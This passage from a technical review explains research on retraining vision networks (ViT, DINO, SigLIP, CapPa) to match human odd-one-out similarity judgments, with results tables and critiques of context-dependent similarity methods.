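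As a control, the researchers fitted the transform to deliberately wrong answers, replacing each person's choice with one of the other two images. The CLIP models then did slightly worse than with no transform. The benefits therefore depended on the human answers, not just on the fitting procedure.

### Using a network to generate more judgments

A linear map can only recombine the features that a network already computes. Retraining can change those features, but it needs judgments of many more photographs than the 1,854 in the THINGS triplets. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) addressed this shortage by using one network to generate judgments for training others.

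The researchers started with a "teacher", a large version of the caption-trained transformer SigLIP, and fitted a linear map from its embeddings to the THINGS judgments. They used VICE to estimate how likely people were to choose each image, and fitted the map to these probabilities rather than to single choices, so the teacher also learned which triplets people find uncertain. The map raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.24 to 61.70 percent, against a ceiling of 66.67 percent.

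They then computed the teacher's embeddings for 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sorted them into 500 clusters. From these they drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. They used the teacher's similarities, not human judgments, to give each photograph in a triplet a probability of being the odd one out.

Finally, they retrained other networks, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For one triplet, the quantity to minimise is

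L = Σ p(k) log(p(k) / q(k)) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖², summed over the three images k

where p(k) is the teacher's probability that image k is the odd one out and q(k) is the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 percent and the student's are 40, 30 and 30, the sum is 0.20. It is zero if they match exactly. The last term keeps the student's weights θ close to their original values θ₀, so that the student retains what it learned before.

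The main comparisons use seven student models, all vision transformers. Three were trained on ImageNet labels, and the others were DINO, DINOv2, a smaller SigLIP and CapPa, which was trained to write captions. The researchers used a single architecture because earlier work had found that architecture did not significantly affect agreement with people, and because the large vision models in practical use were transformers. However, the controlled comparison in that earlier work included only convolutional networks.

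### Agreement at three levels of abstraction

The researchers also collected new odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Coarse triplets show images of three different kinds of thing, fine triplets show three images of the same kind, and boundary triplets show two images of one kind and one of another. Five people judged each triplet. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a network matched the majority's choice, before and after retraining.

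| Network | Coarse, before | Coarse, after | Fine, before | Fine, after | Boundary, before | Boundary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet labels | 40.1 | 67.1 | 51.3 | 58.9 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 59.5 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 70.4 | 93.1 |
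| DINO | 52.4 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 93.5 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 82.0 | 93.8 |
| Human ceiling | 61.9 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Retraining improved scores most on coarse triplets. The label-trained ViT-L was barely above chance before retraining and had the highest score afterwards. The gains were smaller on fine triplets, where every network stayed below the ceiling.

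Networks could exceed the ceiling because it measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four, whereas the networks' scores measure agreement with the majority of all five.

Retraining greatly reduced the differences between networks. On coarse triplets, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 22 points to 3. The supplement to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* concludes that the retrained networks match people equally well whatever their architecture, training data or objective. The results support this for training data and objective, but they can't support it for architecture, because all the retrained networks were transformers.

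The study tested some convolutional networks without retraining them. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 46.5 percent on coarse triplets, 50.0 on fine ones and 91.9 on boundary ones. It beat the label-trained ViT-B at all three levels, by 10 points on the coarse triplets. The networks' training recipes may explain some of that difference, but the result is further evidence against a general advantage for transformers.

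### Missing or underweighted information

To find out what retraining added, the researchers compared it with a linear map alone. They also retrained the students with a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgments. These are the percentages of THINGS choices that each version predicted:

| Network | Unmodified | Linear map only | Retrained, unfitted teacher | Retrained, fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
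| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 34.9 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINO | 46.8 | 56.8 | 47.9 | 60.6 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 60.5 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| CapPa | 40.6 | 61.0 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 61.5 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

For DINOv2, CapPa and SigLIP, the linear map did almost as well as full retraining. Their embeddings already contained most of the information needed to predict people's choices but weighted it differently. For the label-trained ViT-B, full retraining did 15 points better than the map, so its embedding probably lacked much of that information. The penalty that kept the map close to the original embedding may have widened this gap, since a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet reached 50.5 percent with a less restricted map in the 2022 comparison.

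The missing information came partly from the teacher's caption training and partly from human judgments. A teacher that had not been fitted to those judgments raised the label-trained ViT-B's score to 47.5 percent but slightly lowered DINOv2's. A teacher that had been fitted to them made a large difference for every student.

The students' final scores are a poor guide to their original training, because students that learn the same similarities from the same teacher will end up alike even if they began very differently. The researchers also trained a transformer from random weights on the synthetic judgments alone, and its THINGS accuracy was almost as high as that of the retrained networks. How much each student had to change is a better guide to its original embedding than its score after retraining.

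### Effects on other tasks

Before retraining, the label-trained ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards they lay closer to other animals. This kind of change should help when a network has to recognise a broad category from a few examples, and the results mostly bear that out:

- Classification from one labelled example per class improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset.
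- All the networks became better at recognising new members of a broad category, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians.
- Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 points.

The human judgments account for only part of the improvement in one-example classification, most of which remained when the researchers used the unfitted teacher. The fitted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, a reliable but small advantage.

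Retraining also made SigLIP slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions of objects, and DINO slightly worse at judging which of two distorted image patches people would find closer to the original. The linear map alone caused a larger drop, lowering the label-trained ViT-S's score on fine triplets from 51.3 to 43.4 percent. Fitting an embedding to broad distinctions can therefore make it less human-like on fine ones.

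The researchers retrained DINO and SigLIP directly on the THINGS judgments, without a teacher. In almost every setting, one-example classification on ImageNet became worse than with the original network. Agreement with people on THINGS was also lower than after training on the synthetic judgments, which suggests that the networks had overfitted to the small set of photographs.

### Similarity that depends on context

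Even a retrained embedding takes no account of context. People may group a horse-drawn cart with a canoe because both are vehicles, but with a dog if they are also looking at a deer. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, from April 2026, therefore made the similarity of images i and j depend on a context image c:

s(i,j|c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings after a fitted linear map, scaled to length one. A small network computes the matrix A(c) from the context image's embedding. The matrix selects and weights 16 or 32 directions in the embedding.

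Suppose the first number in an embedding represents animals and the second represents vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the horse-drawn cart is (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If adding a deer as context doubles the weight of the first number and halves the weight of the second, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

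The human data came from ImageNet-HSJ, in which people saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers combined the two chosen photographs with an unchosen one, which they treated as the odd one out, and used the central photograph as the context. The table shows accuracy on about 126,000 test trials for three transformers and their retrained versions from the *Nature* study.

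| Network | Unmodified (%) | Fitted, without context (%) | Fitted, with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, retrained | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, retrained | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT, class labels | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, class labels, retrained | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

In the study's paired comparisons, context added about 8 to 9 points for every network. Even with context, the label-trained ViT scored 13 points lower than its retrained version, so context could not make up for what its embedding lacked. The retrained networks again differed little from one another.

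This gain is weaker evidence than it seems that similarities shift. The odd one out was defined as the photograph that the person had found less similar to the central photograph, so a model could predict it from fixed distances by picking whichever photograph was furthest from the centre. The study compared its model only with versions that had no access to the central photograph, so some of the gain may come from having that access. A comparison with fixed distances to the central photograph would show how much the changing weights add. The researchers also split the data by trial rather than by photograph, so the test does not show how well the method works on new images.

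### Whether a retrained model explains human judgments

One objection to all these methods is that a model trained on human judgments no longer explains them. If an unmodified embedding matches human judgments, its training objective and images may be enough to produce a human-like similarity space. A match from a retrained embedding can't support that conclusion, because part of the embedding's structure comes from human judgments.

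The retrained networks also predict judgments they were not trained on, so they did more than memorise answers about THINGS photographs. In the *Nature* study, the label-trained ViT-B's correlation with similarities from a task in which people arranged 118 photographs rose from 0.06 to 0.75 after retraining. On Peterson and colleagues' mixed set of photographs, it rose from 0.09 to 0.70.

Within single categories, such as animals or furniture, the same network's average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.45. But retraining with the unfitted teacher raised it to 0.42, so human judgments added very little within categories. They mostly taught the networks how broad categories relate to one another.

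Response times test the retrained networks against a human measure they were not trained on. People take longer over triplets they find difficult, and a network's uncertainty can be measured by how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the three answers. On coarse triplets, the correlation between response time and network uncertainty was at most 0.18 before retraining and 0.48 to 0.51 afterwards. The test is not fully independent, because the teacher had learned from estimates of human uncertainty.

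In another check, 49 people rated the pairs of photographs on which the student networks of the fitted and unfitted teachers differed most. Every person gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the fitted teacher's student represented as more similar. However, the instructions were to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured a network trained to represent meaning.

These results show that a network can learn a similarity space that holds for new photographs and tasks, rather than just memorising the judgments it was trained on. They do not show how people come to have such a space, so the objection about explanation remains. They also concern similarity more than categorisation. An adjusted DINOv2 did well in Demircan and colleagues' category-learning task, but that task was based on THINGS judgments. Typicality ratings, boundaries on morph continua and choices of teaching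 examples would be more independent tests, as long as researchers did not refit the embeddings to each one.
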